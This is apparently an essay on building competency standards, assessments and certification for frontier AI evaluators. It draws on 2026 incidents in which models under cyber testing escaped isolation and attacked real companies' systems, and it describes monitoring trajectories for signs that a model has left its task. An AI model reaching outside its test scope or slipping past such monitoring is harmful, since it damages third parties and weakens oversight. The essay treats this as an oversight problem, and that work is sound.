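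A vague account of an incident makes it impossible to tell what kind of failing it was. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Irregular attributed the match to a human oversight, but added that the real company's web domain wasn't widely known and that somebody can register a matching domain after the test is ready. If someone overlooked the match, evaluators may need a better habit of checking names. If the domain was obscure, they need a better search tool, and if it appeared later, someone has to repeat the check before each run. As Woodward complained to The Record, Irregular didn't specify in its post which explanation applied. It also left out dates and the total number of incidents, both of which the UK AI Security Institute had published for its own case.

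The evaluator doesn't control what her employer publishes. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it didn't need to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. An evaluator there could have promptly reported everything to her manager, and the public might still not have heard of it before September.

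### Three ways of organising competencies

Before writing the statements, the analyst has to choose a format. The NICE framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains for cybersecurity jobs, has short statements of three kinds. A task statement describes a piece of work, and knowledge and skill statements describe what a person needs in order to do it. In this format, part of the evaluator's job might look like this:

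- Task: Verify that an evaluation environment is isolated from outside networks.
- Knowledge: Knowledge of the ways in which a test environment can connect to outside networks.
- Skill: Skill in testing an environment for unintended connections.

NICE also groups knowledge and skills into competency areas, one of which is AI security. It covers protecting AI systems from attack, keeping them contained, and countering the malicious use of AI. Containment is clearly relevant to our evaluator, but finding out what a model can do would need separate statements.

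Short statements are easy to reuse because the same piece of knowledge can support many tasks. But they have no levels or standard of performance, so "skill in testing" fits both a trainee who follows a checklist and the person who wrote it. NICE also has no separate category for attitudes.

SFIA's seven levels of responsibility fill part of that gap. They range from following instructions to setting an organisation's strategy, and rise with a person's autonomy, influence and the complexity of their work. This helps an employer distinguish junior from senior staff across very different jobs. But a person can have a great deal of responsibility and still be bad at checking a test environment. Taking the tasks from NICE and basing the levels on SFIA's idea of autonomy works better than using either format alone.

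*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) divides the competence of safety engineers into five dimensions: domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. Someone may know every clause of a safety standard but not understand the machine well enough to recognise a new way for it to fail. Siddique argues that only a few people with unusual careers are strong in all five, so teams should combine people with different profiles. He was writing about physical systems such as robots and vehicles, and he has no data showing that competence divides this way, but the dimensions are still a good way of finding gaps. For instance, a draft for the evaluator role that lists only domain knowledge probably came from people who have read about failed tests but never had to investigate one. The analyst has to add attitudes separately, because a person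 could be excellent on all five dimensions and still keep quiet about a bad result.

### Three statements for the evaluator

A full competency statement describes what the evaluator does, when, and to what standard, along with the knowledge, skill and attitude the work requires. These three come from the 2026 incidents.

Before each run, the evaluator verifies the model's isolation by testing which systems it can reach. She records the result and starts the run only if it matches the test plan. She knows how a test environment can connect to outside networks, including through equipment that a supplier controls, and can test for these connections herself. She postpones any run whose isolation she can't verify, even if this delays a launch.

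The evaluator can read a trajectory, which is the full record of a run, including the model's actions, the responses it received and any reasoning it wrote down. During a run, she examines each alert from the monitoring system within fifteen minutes, reads a sample of the parts of the record that produced no alerts, and decides whether the model is still within scope and the test is still working. She knows the common signs of a broken test and of a model that has left its task, and she can check the model's explanations against what it did. She also looks for evidence against the result she expects.

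The stopping and reporting competency requires an evaluator to stop a run immediately when she has reason to think it has affected anything outside its scope, preserve the records, and tell the lab's incident contact within an hour. She knows who the contact is and which actions would destroy evidence. She can write a report that separates what happened from what she suspects. She reports even if she is not yet certain or may have made the mistake herself.

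| | Level 1: with supervision | Level 2: independently | Level 3: for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying isolation | Runs the team's standard checks on a familiar environment. Gets a colleague to review the results before starting. | Works out which checks a new environment needs, including a supplier's, and carries them out. | Sets the checks for the team and its suppliers. Plants faults to find out whether the checks catch them. |
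| Reading trajectories | Recognises the problems in the team's guide and passes unclear cases to a colleague. | Recognises problems that aren't in the guide and decides whether the run can continue. | Decides what the monitors look for and how much people read. Investigates problems that others missed. |
| Stopping and reporting | Stops the run, preserves the records and reports what she saw. | Also works out which other runs may have the same problem, and stops them. | Also decides whether to suspend a whole class of tests, and proposes changes that would prevent a repeat. |

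The fifteen-minute and one-hour limits are examples, and each lab should set its own according to how quickly a model could do damage. The three levels differ in how independently a person works, but people at every level have the same authority to stop a run, because the most junior person may well be the one on duty at night.

### Taste, judgement and the willingness to raise concerns

Some of what makes an evaluator good, such as research taste (the sense of which questions are worth pursuing), is hard to put into statements like these. An analyst can describe part of it as behaviour. For example, given ten possible tests and time for three, the evaluator chooses those whose results could change the decision about a release, and explains why she rejected the rest. That description is useful, but it leaves out the ability to see that the test that matters is one nobody had thought of. Good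 researchers also disagree about which questions are promising, and it may take years to find out who was right.

Judgement under uncertainty is a little easier. An evaluator can write down before a run how likely she thinks the model is to succeed, compare this with the result, and say in her report what evidence would change her mind. Siddique describes judgement as something people develop through feedback on their predictions. Evaluators get this feedback on whether a model passes a test, but seldom on whether it would have helped a real attacker, because that would take a real attack. A good record of predicting test results is therefore only weak evidence of good judgement about real attacks.

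"Has the courage to speak up" is useless as a standard for willingness to raise concerns, because no assessor can observe courage. To restate an attitude as behaviour, the analyst asks what a person with that attitude would do when acting on it carries a personal risk. The evaluator in the earlier example of failed cyberattack tests might have to meet this standard: "When she believes that a result isn't sound enough to support a release decision, she says so in her report and tells the person making the decision, even after her manager has asked her to leave it out."

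Restating an attitude as behaviour gives an assessor something to look for, but it leaves out the person's reasons. Someone who raises every small doubt to protect herself may satisfy the statement more often than a colleague who speaks up once about something serious and suffers for it. People may also behave differently when they know an assessor is watching. The behaviour depends on the employer too. If a lab punishes the first evaluator who delays a launch, the others will probably start keeping quiet, and the assessor will learn more about the lab than about them from their silence. The restated version is still much better than leaving attitude out, provided that nobody treats it as a measurement of character.

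### Cutting the draft

By this stage the draft is usually too long, because every expert adds a favourite item and nobody wants to remove a colleague's. Sixty competencies at three levels make 180 descriptions, and an assessor who spent twenty minutes on each competency would need twenty hours per candidate. In practice, assessors will tick most of the boxes without checking. A dozen competencies is probably enough for the evaluator role. The analyst can merge any two that nobody would assess separately, and move details such as the names of tools into a supporting guide.

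Vague verbs cause as much trouble. Nobody can watch a person "understand", "be aware of" or "support" something. An assessor can check "understands containment" if it is rewritten as "lists every route by which the model could reach an outside system and shows how she tested each one". "Ensures" is worse, because it makes the evaluator responsible for an outcome that may depend on other people. She can only test isolation, report what she found and refuse to start, though a lab might want to write "ensures isolation" after the 2026 incidents.

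A third habit, which McClelland criticized, is to list a credential instead of an ability, such as "degree in computer science" or "five years in security". A credential is a guess about where people acquire the ability, and a similar guess would have excluded most of the responsible-AI managers whom Rismani and Moon interviewed. The analyst should state the ability that the degree is supposed to provide, or drop the requirement if they can't name one.

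### Having experts check the result

The Delphi method suits this last step. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts. An organiser sends each expert the same questions, then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in person. The experts then answer again and may change their minds. After two or three rounds, the organiser stops and reports any remaining disagreement.

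For a role with few incumbents, a Delphi panel can include evaluators from several labs, as well as security engineers, incident responders and the people who act on evaluators' reports. The method is weaker in a small field because experts may recognise each other's opinions despite the anonymity, and many of them learned the work in the same few places. It also collects opinions about the work, so it is a poor way to discover what experts do without noticing, which is a reason to study incidents first and use Delphi afterwards.

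The panel should write down its own ideas before it sees anybody's draft, particularly one from a language model. Siddique uses "competence shadow" for the way an AI-written safety analysis narrows the thinking of the person who reviews it. In his illustration, an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the safety issues and the AI finds 65 percent. He supposes that if she starts from the AI's analysis, she considers only 80 percent of the range of failures and has 30 percent of her effort left for independent search. She also keeps only 70 percent of the findings that the AI lacks, and her managers cut her time to 60 percent. Multiplying these four figures by her original 85 percent gives her about a 9 percent chance of finding an issue that the AI missed. Together they then find about 68 percent of the issues, compared with the 85 percent she finds alone. If she does her own analysis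 first and then asks the AI for gaps, they find 90 percent in Siddique's model.

He chose these numbers for illustration rather than measuring them, and multiplying so many penalties together is bound to produce a bad result. It is also hard to believe that an engineer who normally finds 85 percent of the issues would overlook nine in ten of those missing from a draft. But following the advice by asking ten experts for their own lists takes only an extra week or so.

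Once there is a list, the panel can vote on it. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple measure in 1975, the content validity ratio. Each expert marks an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts call it essential, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. With ten experts, nine votes give (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8, and six votes give (6 − 5)/5 = 0.2.

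Six "essential" votes out of ten are weak support for a competency, because ten experts tossing coins would produce six or more about 38 percent of the time. They would produce eight or more about 5.5 percent of the time, just over the usual 5 percent limit, and nine or more about 1 percent of the time. Chance agreement is harder to rule out for a role with few incumbents. If four experts all vote "essential", the ratio is 1, but four coin tosses would give the same result about 6 percent of the time. With so few experts, the analyst will learn more from their reasons than from the ratio.

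Even a high ratio shows only that these experts agree about this item. It can't identify competencies missing from the list. Showing that people who have the competency do the job better would require comparing assessment results with later performance. If most of the panel came from three labs, nine votes may also reflect a habit those labs share.

The 2026 incidents suggest that such a vote can go badly wrong. Suppose that in June a panel of ten evaluators had voted on the item "tests a supplier's environment for outside connections before every run". Several labs were relying on the same supplier, and Anthropic didn't know that its tests had been reaching the internet since at least January. Many of the panel might reasonably have called the item useful but not essential, and the analyst would have dropped it. By September all ten would probably have called it essential, although the work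 hadn't changed. An analyst who has a record of a serious incident should keep the competency it points to, even if the panel votes it down.

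## Assessing what people can do

A lab with a good list of competencies still has to assess which of its evaluators have them. Its main decision is how closely each assessment should resemble the real work.

### Miller's pyramid

In 1990 George Miller, an American medical educator, sorted assessments into four levels, which he drew as a pyramid with knowledge at the bottom and everyday practice at the top. Medical exams mostly tested what students knew, and Miller wanted schools to pay more attention to what doctors did with patients. The table applies the four levels to checking that a model under test can't reach outside systems.

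| Level | Method | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Knowledge test | Lists the ways a test environment can connect to outside networks |
| Knows how | Case discussion | Reads a description of a supplier's environment and explains how she would check it |
| Shows how | Work sample or simulation | Finds a connection that the assessor has left open |
| Does | Observed work | Checks the isolation before every run in an ordinary month |

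Higher-level assessments give better evidence of how someone would do the job, but they take more time and money. A knowledge test costs little more for 300 people than for 30, whereas a work sample needs a realistic test environment, and observing real work takes weeks per person. It therefore makes sense to start with the lowest level and stop when someone fails. An evaluator who can't explain how a model might escape, for example, isn't ready for a month of observation. Passing a low level is much weaker evidence than failing it, because many people can describe a check that they couldn't carry out.

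Observation can't replace the other methods, however, because it tends to miss rare events. To learn whether an evaluator would stop a run that had reached somebody else's computers, a lab has to stage such an incident.

### Choosing applicants and finding gaps in staff

An assessment that works for hiring may be useless for deciding what to teach existing staff. To hire, a lab needs to rank applicants by how well they will probably do the job. A general ability test can help with that, but a low score doesn't show a manager which skills to teach. That requires a separate result for each competency. A work sample can serve both purposes if the assessor marks each step, because the total helps to rank applicants and the individual marks show where each person went wrong.

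People also behave differently depending on what an assessment is for. Applicants try to look as good as they can. Employees may admit to a weakness if it leads to an afternoon of training, but probably won't if it could cost them a bonus. A lab should therefore keep training assessments separate from pay decisions, or its staff will learn to hide the gaps the assessments are meant to find.

### What predicts job performance

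Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from an assessment. In hiring, the conclusion is that a high scorer will do the job well, so psychologists usually measure validity as the correlation between people's scores and later ratings of their performance. For more than two decades, the best-known figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, recalculated the figures and found that most of them were too high. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new estimates side by side:

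| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | In a tenth of settings, validity is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job-knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| General ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a written scale. Unstructured interviews have less than half the validity of structured ones for predicting job performance, and years of experience hardly predict it.

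Most of the fall comes from undoing a correction for range restriction, the problem that also affected the study of scientists McClelland cited. When an employer hires only high scorers, their scores are too similar to correlate strongly with performance, so researchers raise the correlation to compensate. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores among those hired is about 60 percent of the spread among all applicants, and the correction raises the correlation by about two thirds.

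Correcting for the narrower spread of scores among people who were hired is reasonable when researchers test applicants and wait to see how they perform. But in about 80 percent of the studies, researchers tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen by some other method. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the spread of scores in such a group is usually at least 90 percent of the spread among applicants, so the correction should be small. Earlier researchers had calculated a large correction from studies of applicants and applied it to both kinds of study. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had done this too and had taught it to their students.

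Their critics mostly wanted to defend general ability tests. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, pointed out that most of the data on ability came from the US Employment Service, whose manual reports the spread of scores in each sample. Scores in these samples, including those of existing employees, varied much less than in the working population, so they thought a large correction was justified. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, suggested that this may be because people gravitate towards jobs that match their ability, even if no employer tests them. He also objected that the 1998 figure was for jobs of medium complexity, while the new one mixed jobs of all kinds.

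Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, also challenged the decision not to correct studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they do support a correction when researchers have the information to make one. Other work since then favours lower figures. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, traced some of the overestimation to researchers using national norms instead of the spread among recent local applicants. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only studies from this century, with 40,740 people in 153 samples, and put the validity of general ability at .22. Ones and Viswesvaran had already criticized an early version of that analysis for leaving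 most of its studies uncorrected. Several of the critics published a joint defence of ability testing in 2025.

A lab hiring an evaluator doesn't have to wait for this dispute to be settled. Schmidt and Hunter also ranked work samples highest and structured interviews level with ability tests, so both sets of figures support testing people on something close to the job. The lab can also combine methods. Sackett and colleagues found that a combination of six common methods has a validity of .61 with an ability test and .56 without one. In their American data, ability tests also had the largest average gap between Black and White test takers, at .79 standard deviations compared with .23 for structured interviews. An employer concerned about that gap can drop the ability test with little loss of validity.

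### How far these figures apply to research jobs

None of these estimates is specific to research, let alone to AI safety. The closest evidence is probably Ones and Viswesvaran's breakdown of the Employment Service data by job complexity. Before any correction, ability correlated .32 with performance in professional and managerial jobs and .13 in unskilled ones. Their preferred correction raises these figures to .74 and .39. Whichever correction is right, ability seems to matter more in complex jobs, so the pooled figure of .31 may be too low for researchers.

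People who apply to a frontier lab have usually come through demanding degrees and jobs, so they are likely to be much more alike in ability than the general population. An ability test will therefore distinguish between them less well, no matter how much ability matters for the work.

Research performance is also hard to rate. Reliability is the degree to which an assessment gives the same result when it is repeated or when a different assessor does it. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of .61 for performance ratings in ordinary jobs and .46 for managers. Ratings of researchers may well be as unreliable as those of managers, since it can take years to see whether a researcher chose a good question. If so, any study of how to hire researchers would be comparing candidates' scores with an unreliable measure of their performance.

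Work samples and knowledge tests only suit people who have already learned the job. A lab choosing juniors to train has more reason to use an ability test, since ability has long been a strong predictor of success in training. When hiring an experienced evaluator, the lab should use a work sample and a structured interview.

The quality of the interview matters a great deal. Validity for structured interviews ranges from about .18 to .66 in the middle 80 percent of settings, and Kulikowski complains that managers have no ready-made standard structured interview to use. A good question for our evaluator would be, "Tell me about a time when you decided that a test result was wrong. What made you suspicious, and what did you do next?" The interviewers should agree on what a strong answer contains before they meet any candidates, and score each answer separately before discussing it.

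### Choosing the top 3 percent

A validity of .4 is about as good as any single method gets. Suppose a programme uses such a method to pick the top 3 percent of its applicants, and that scores and later performance follow a bivariate normal distribution (both are bell-shaped, and a straight line describes the relationship between them). The average performance of the people it picks, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is

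$$r \times \frac{\varphi(z)}{p} = 0.4 \times \frac{0.0680}{0.03} \approx 0.91$$

Here r is the validity, p is the share of applicants picked, z is the cut-off that 3 percent of applicants exceed (1.88 standard deviations above the mean), and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. This is a good result because the average person picked would outperform about 82 percent of all applicants.

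The programme does much worse at finding the very best people. Under the same assumptions, only 14.7 percent of the applicants who would really have been in the top 3 percent get in. With 1,000 applicants and 30 places, the programme takes four or five of the best 30, while a lottery would take about one. Even with a validity of .6, which would require combining several good methods, the programme would find only about eight.

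Many researchers enter AI safety through training programmes called fellowships. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, although that figure comes from the author's unpublished research. The author expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from AI safety fellowships in 2026. Some fellowships get thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each.

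The calculation is only a rough guide to these programmes. If half the applicants are obviously unsuitable, rejecting them is easy, and the method looks better than it is at separating the rest. A tired reviewer who skims an application for five minutes may fall well short of .4. Fellowships also want a good fit with particular mentors, so they aren't trying to find the top 3 percent on a single scale.

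Rejection from a fellowship is very weak evidence about a person's ability. An applicant starts with a 3 percent chance of being in the true top 3 percent, and still has about a 2.6 percent chance after a rejection. An employer who ignores people because a fellowship turned them down therefore excludes most of the best candidates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that people who narrowly miss a place could go straight to the second round of another programme, which seems sensible and would take little effort.

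A programme can also be less strict at the start. If a cheap first stage with a validity of .4 lets through the top 20 percent of scorers instead of the top 3 percent, about half of the best applicants get through, and the programme can spend its money on a work sample for that 20 percent.

### References, work trials and mentor evaluations

The AI safety hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 considered having worked with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

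Employers' preference for references from colleagues is reasonable, since a colleague has spent months watching the candidate do actual work, which is the top level of Miller's pyramid. But only people who have already worked with someone in the field can get such a reference, and most of them got that chance through a fellowship or a personal connection. If fellowships miss most of the best applicants, employers who rely on references from fellowships will miss the same people.

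To get better evidence, some interviewees wanted to watch candidates for longer, because three months often isn't enough to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials purely for hiring, which they thought would let them screen four or five times as many people. These proposals don't really conflict, because they suit different skills. A candidate for an evaluator role can show in four weeks that she can run a sound test on a question someone gives her, but it may take a year to find out whether she can pick the right question herself.

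Both are expensive, mainly because they take up the time of senior staff, which these employers say they lack. Suppose a senior evaluator spends five hours a week with each person on a four-week trial. Five candidates will take up 100 hours of her time, whereas she could mark five four-hour work samples in a day. A trial also favours people who can take a month off. Someone with children, a job or a restrictive visa may have to decline, and the lab won't find out how good they are. Trials are probably best used at the very end, with one or two people who have already passed a work sample.

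Third, the interviewees proposed that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. This takes far less work than a trial, because the mentor has already observed the fellow. MATS reports that employers give substantial weight to such evaluations when they know the person writing them.

Mentors are likely to score too leniently because they often choose their own fellows, like them by the end, and look good when those fellows get hired. The programme also benefits from those hires. If every mentor gives fours and fives, employers learn no more from the form than from the professor's letter. A programme could ask mentors to rank a fellow against the last ten they supervised, show employers how each mentor usually scores, and check after a year whether the people with high scores did well.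 But a new mentor has no past scores to calibrate against, and one who has supervised only three people has few fellows to compare.

A single mentor's opinion is also unreliable. If one rating has a reliability of .6, the Spearman-Brown formula gives .75 for the average of two independent ratings. A second rating would therefore help a lot, but only if the second rater has worked with the fellow and hasn't read the first rater's form. Employers should also make sure that someone without a mentor can produce comparable evidence. Otherwise the standard form will make it easier to hire insiders.

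### When AI can do the test

A work sample shows less about a candidate if an AI model can do it. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how this happened at Anthropic, where he is a lead on the team that makes code run faster on AI chips. In late 2023 he spent two weeks designing a take-home test in which candidates sped up a program on a simulated chip. They had four hours and could use AI. More than 1,000 people took the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team, including several strong engineers straight out of university whom it might have overlooked based on their résumés.

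By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole problem to Claude, Anthropic's own model. Then a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 beat almost every candidate. Hume wrote a second version of the test that started where that model began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours, mainly to make scheduling easier. The new version lasted several months. Then Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and stopped, concluding, as most human candidates did, that the program couldn't get any faster. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick for speeding the program up further, and after two hours it had matched the best human result.

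Hume rejected some colleagues' suggestion to ban AI, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because people use AI on the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to beat Claude by a clear margin. But people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, so Hume feared that their best strategy would be to let Claude do the work.

Hume then tried a harder problem, based on one of the trickiest tasks he had done at Anthropic. Claude solved that too when he gave it longer to think, probably because many engineers have struggled with similar problems and written about them. He finally succeeded with a set of puzzles in a tiny programming language unlike anything an engineer would normally use. Candidates got no debugging tools and had to decide whether to build their own. Opus 4.5 failed the one puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues confirmed that people could do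 better than the model. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work.

Hume was sorry to lose the realism of the original test. The loss also matters for validity, because the puzzles are no longer a sample of the job. They test whether someone can reason through an unfamiliar problem, so they are a bit more like an ability test. Hume offers only early impressions of how well the puzzles predict performance, and he wrote in January 2026, before Anthropic released several stronger models, so the puzzles may no longer work. With no time limit, the fastest human solution to the original problem was still well ahead of Claude's best, but few applicants will spend weeks on a test.

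Labs that assess evaluators have the same choices as Hume. Banning AI makes sense for short, supervised exercises that test what an evaluator must be able to do unaided, such as recognising from a log that a test has broken. It makes much less sense for work done at home, where honest candidates will obey the rule and lose places to those who don't. If the lab allows AI, it should give everyone the same model and the same budget, or the assessment will partly measure who can afford the better subscription. It should also have the model attempt the task without human help before any candidate sees it, and retire the task if the model passes.

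A third option is to test whether people can check an AI's work. This ability already seems to separate good engineers from weak ones. MATS heard that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and get it corrected, while juniors often accept it and leave their team to rewrite it later. Alenezi (2026), in *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, a review of 48 publications, also makes critical evaluation one of the main competencies for software engineers. It reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from about 76 percent in 2024 to 84 percent in 2025, while their trust in the results fell. (Alenezi had AI agents find and analyse the publications, although he reports checking them against the originals.)

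To assess our evaluator, the lab could give her an AI-written report on a cyber test, along with the logs. The report contains ten conclusions, and the logs contradict four of them. She has an hour to decide which conclusions she would sign. The assessor has to count the sound conclusions she rejects as well as the errors she catches, because someone who rejected all ten would catch every error without showing that they can tell sound conclusions from faulty ones.

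AI could undermine such an exercise too, since another model may find the same four faults. Hume found that checking whether a system is correct is now a large part of his engineers' work, and that this skill is very hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. A sensible compromise for the evaluator would be a work sample with AI allowed, a supervised checking exercise without it, and half an hour in which she explains her decisions, including why she trusted the model's output, to someone who knows the work.

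### Judgement, attitudes and faking

It is harder to assess whether an evaluator will speak up about a bad result, because nearly everyone knows what the assessor wants to hear. One common method is the situational judgement test, which describes a difficult situation and offers several responses. An item for the evaluator might read:

> Three of your twenty runs ended because a tool crashed. The report is due tomorrow, and your manager says three runs won't change the conclusion. Should you (a) send the report as it is, (b) send it with a note about the crashes, (c) repeat the runs and tell the person deciding on the release that the report will be late, or (d) raise the problem at the next team meeting?

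Experts answer the item first, and their answers become the marking scheme. Choosing between (b) and (c) takes some judgement because the better answer depends on what the crashes might have hidden. If one option were obviously courageous and the other three obviously were not, the item would test only reading comprehension.

The test can ask what a person *should* do or what she *would* do. Sackett and colleagues give both kinds a validity of .26 for overall job performance, which is useful but modest, and isn't specific to speaking up. Faking is a bigger problem for "would" questions, because a candidate can claim to be braver than she is. "Should" questions avoid this, but they test only whether she *knows how* to respond, in Miller's terms, and not whether she will.

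Simulations get closer to the real job. The lab could tell an evaluator that it wants to see how quickly she can finish a test, plant a fault that makes the result meaningless, and have a colleague play a manager who is impatient for the report. An assessment centre, in which trained assessors watch people go through several exercises like this, has a validity of about .33. An older analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite found that centres predicted better when the assessors included both psychologists and managers.

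Even a good simulation shows people at their best. In US Army research in the 1980s, soldiers did jobs such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off the steps. Psychologists call this maximum performance, because most people can make an effort for an hour when someone is watching. Typical performance is what people do over months, and it depends much more on motivation. An evaluator who stops the fake test may still let a real one go ahead in a week when everyone is exhausted. The fake test also works only once, because she will tell her colleagues about it.

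For people who already work at the lab, colleagues are the best source on attitudes because they see typical performance. The lab should ask them to describe events instead of rating an employee's integrity. For example, it could ask, "In the past six months, did she report a problem that someone wanted to leave out? What happened?" A friend would have to invent something to give an overly favorable answer. Several colleagues should answer separately, including at least one who acts on the employee's reports. If they recall no such report, the lab shouldn't count that against her, because it may just mean that nothing went wrong.

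Records are harder to fake than any of these. A lab can see how often an evaluator postponed a run because she couldn't verify its isolation, or how quickly she looked at alerts when she didn't expect anyone to check. It could also plant occasional harmless faults in routine work, as long as staff know that it does this but not when. For applicants, the lab has only interviews, exercises and references, so it should accept that it will learn little about their attitudes before they start. It would probably learn more from a probation period with a few planted faults than from any questionnaire.

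### A gap matrix for a team of five

Once a lab has results for each person, it can list them in a table next to what the work requires. The example below uses the levels from the evaluator's competency statements, from 1 (with supervision) to 3 (for the whole team), with 0 for someone who hasn't reached level 1.

| Competency | What the team needs | Amara | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Elif | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
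| Stopping and reporting | Everyone at 1, one person at 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Dev |
| Reading trajectories | Everyone at 1, three people at 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Verifying isolation | Two people at 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Bringing out a model's capabilities | Two people at 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Cyberattack methods | Two people at 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Biological weapons risks | Two people at 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | One person |
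| Writing for decision-makers | Two people at 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | One person |

If the lab required everyone to reach level 2 in every competency, all five team members would fail, even though the team can already do most of its work. Very few people know both cyberattacks and biology well, so a lab that insisted on both would struggle to hire anyone. Dev has the lowest average on the team, but without him the team couldn't test for biological risks.

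Each team member needs some competencies individually, because any of the five may be alone on duty when a run goes wrong. Amara's level 3 in stopping and reporting is no help if she is asleep. The lab should therefore require each person to be able to do whatever may be needed before a colleague can reach them, and require the other competencies only of the team as a whole. If the lab asks for two people in each specialism, one can check the other's work, and the lab can still run its tests if one of them leaves.

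The gaps need different remedies. Dev can probably learn to stop and report a run in a few days, and shouldn't be on duty until he has shown in an exercise that he can do it. Elif or Ben could learn to write better reports over a few months with Chloe's help. Nobody on the team will become a biologist by next year, so the lab has to hire one or arrange for an outside expert to review Dev's tests. If it hires, a competent biologist is a better choice than a brilliant programmer who would score higher in all the other rows.

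Each number should have a date and a source, because it is only as reliable as the assessment behind it. "2, found both planted connections in June" is much more useful than "2, according to her manager". The lab also needs to assess the five people together occasionally, since the matrix doesn't record whether they ask each other for help. For example, Chloe reads trajectories better than the other four, but she could be on duty when a log contains a cyberattack she doesn't recognise. A joint exercise lets the assessor see whether she phones Amara.

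## Deciding whether to certify individuals

A lab can act on its own assessments without showing them to anyone. Certification is for people who can't assess competence themselves and have to rely on an independent body's judgment. It costs money and takes experts' time, so it is only worth having if it solves a particular problem.

### The problems certification can solve

Buyers often can't judge what they are buying. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof argued that if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then stop selling, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. He counted licences among the remedies, since buyers can use them to judge quality they can't check themselves.

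Certification can also protect third parties, such as the neighbours of someone who hires a bad electrician. It can give outsiders a way to prove their ability without knowing anyone in the field. It can also give professionals grounds to refuse a bad instruction, because a manager can't easily dismiss the objection that signing a false report would mean losing a credential.

Researchers who want to work at frontier labs mainly struggle to get hired. The labs can judge them well enough, because they employ people who can read the researchers' papers and run their code. A bad experiment usually wastes time before it hurts anyone, and colleagues can repeat it. But employers strongly prefer people they have already worked with, so an unknown researcher would benefit from independent evidence of her ability.

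An evaluator's lab can also test her skills itself, but the people who rely on her report can't. These include government officials and the companies whose systems a model might attack. They are harmed if she misses a dangerous capability, and in 2026 the tests themselves harmed several companies. She also needs grounds for refusing to sign a report more than most researchers do, since her results can delay a launch. A voluntary credential would protect her only weakly, because the lab could ask a colleague without one to sign instead. If a licence were required, anyone who replaced her would be bound by the same rules.

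All four problems apply to outside auditors. The lab being audited may choose and pay the auditor, and may prefer a lenient one, so informing the buyer isn't enough. Regulators and the public need to know whether an auditor is competent but have the least opportunity to watch her work. An auditor also needs grounds to refuse a client who wants a favourable report, and new firms need a way to compete with those that already know the labs.

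### Credentials on offer in 2026

Nobody seems to offer a certification for frontier evaluators, so the nearest options come from related fields. IAPP, an association best known for privacy credentials, offers the AI Governance Professional certification (AIGP). Its *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) covers the laws that apply to AI and the oversight of AI development and use. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure information technology, has separate credentials for auditors (AAIA) and security managers (AAISM). IEEE, a professional association for engineers, certifies people in AI ethics. CompTIA's *SecAI+*, a certification for cybersecurity staff, launched in February 2026. The AI safety field itself offers certificates for finishing courses such as BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*.

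| Credential | Content | Assessment | Entry requirements | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP (IAPP) | AI law and standards; governing the development and use of AI | 100 multiple-choice questions in three hours | None | Every two years, with continuing education |
| AAIA (ISACA) | AI operations (46%), governance and risk (33%), audit techniques (21%) | 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours | An audit or accounting credential from a set list | Every three years, with ten hours of AI education a year |
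| AAISM (ISACA) | AI governance, risk management, technologies and controls | 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours | One of two security credentials, CISM or CISSP | Ten hours of AI education a year |
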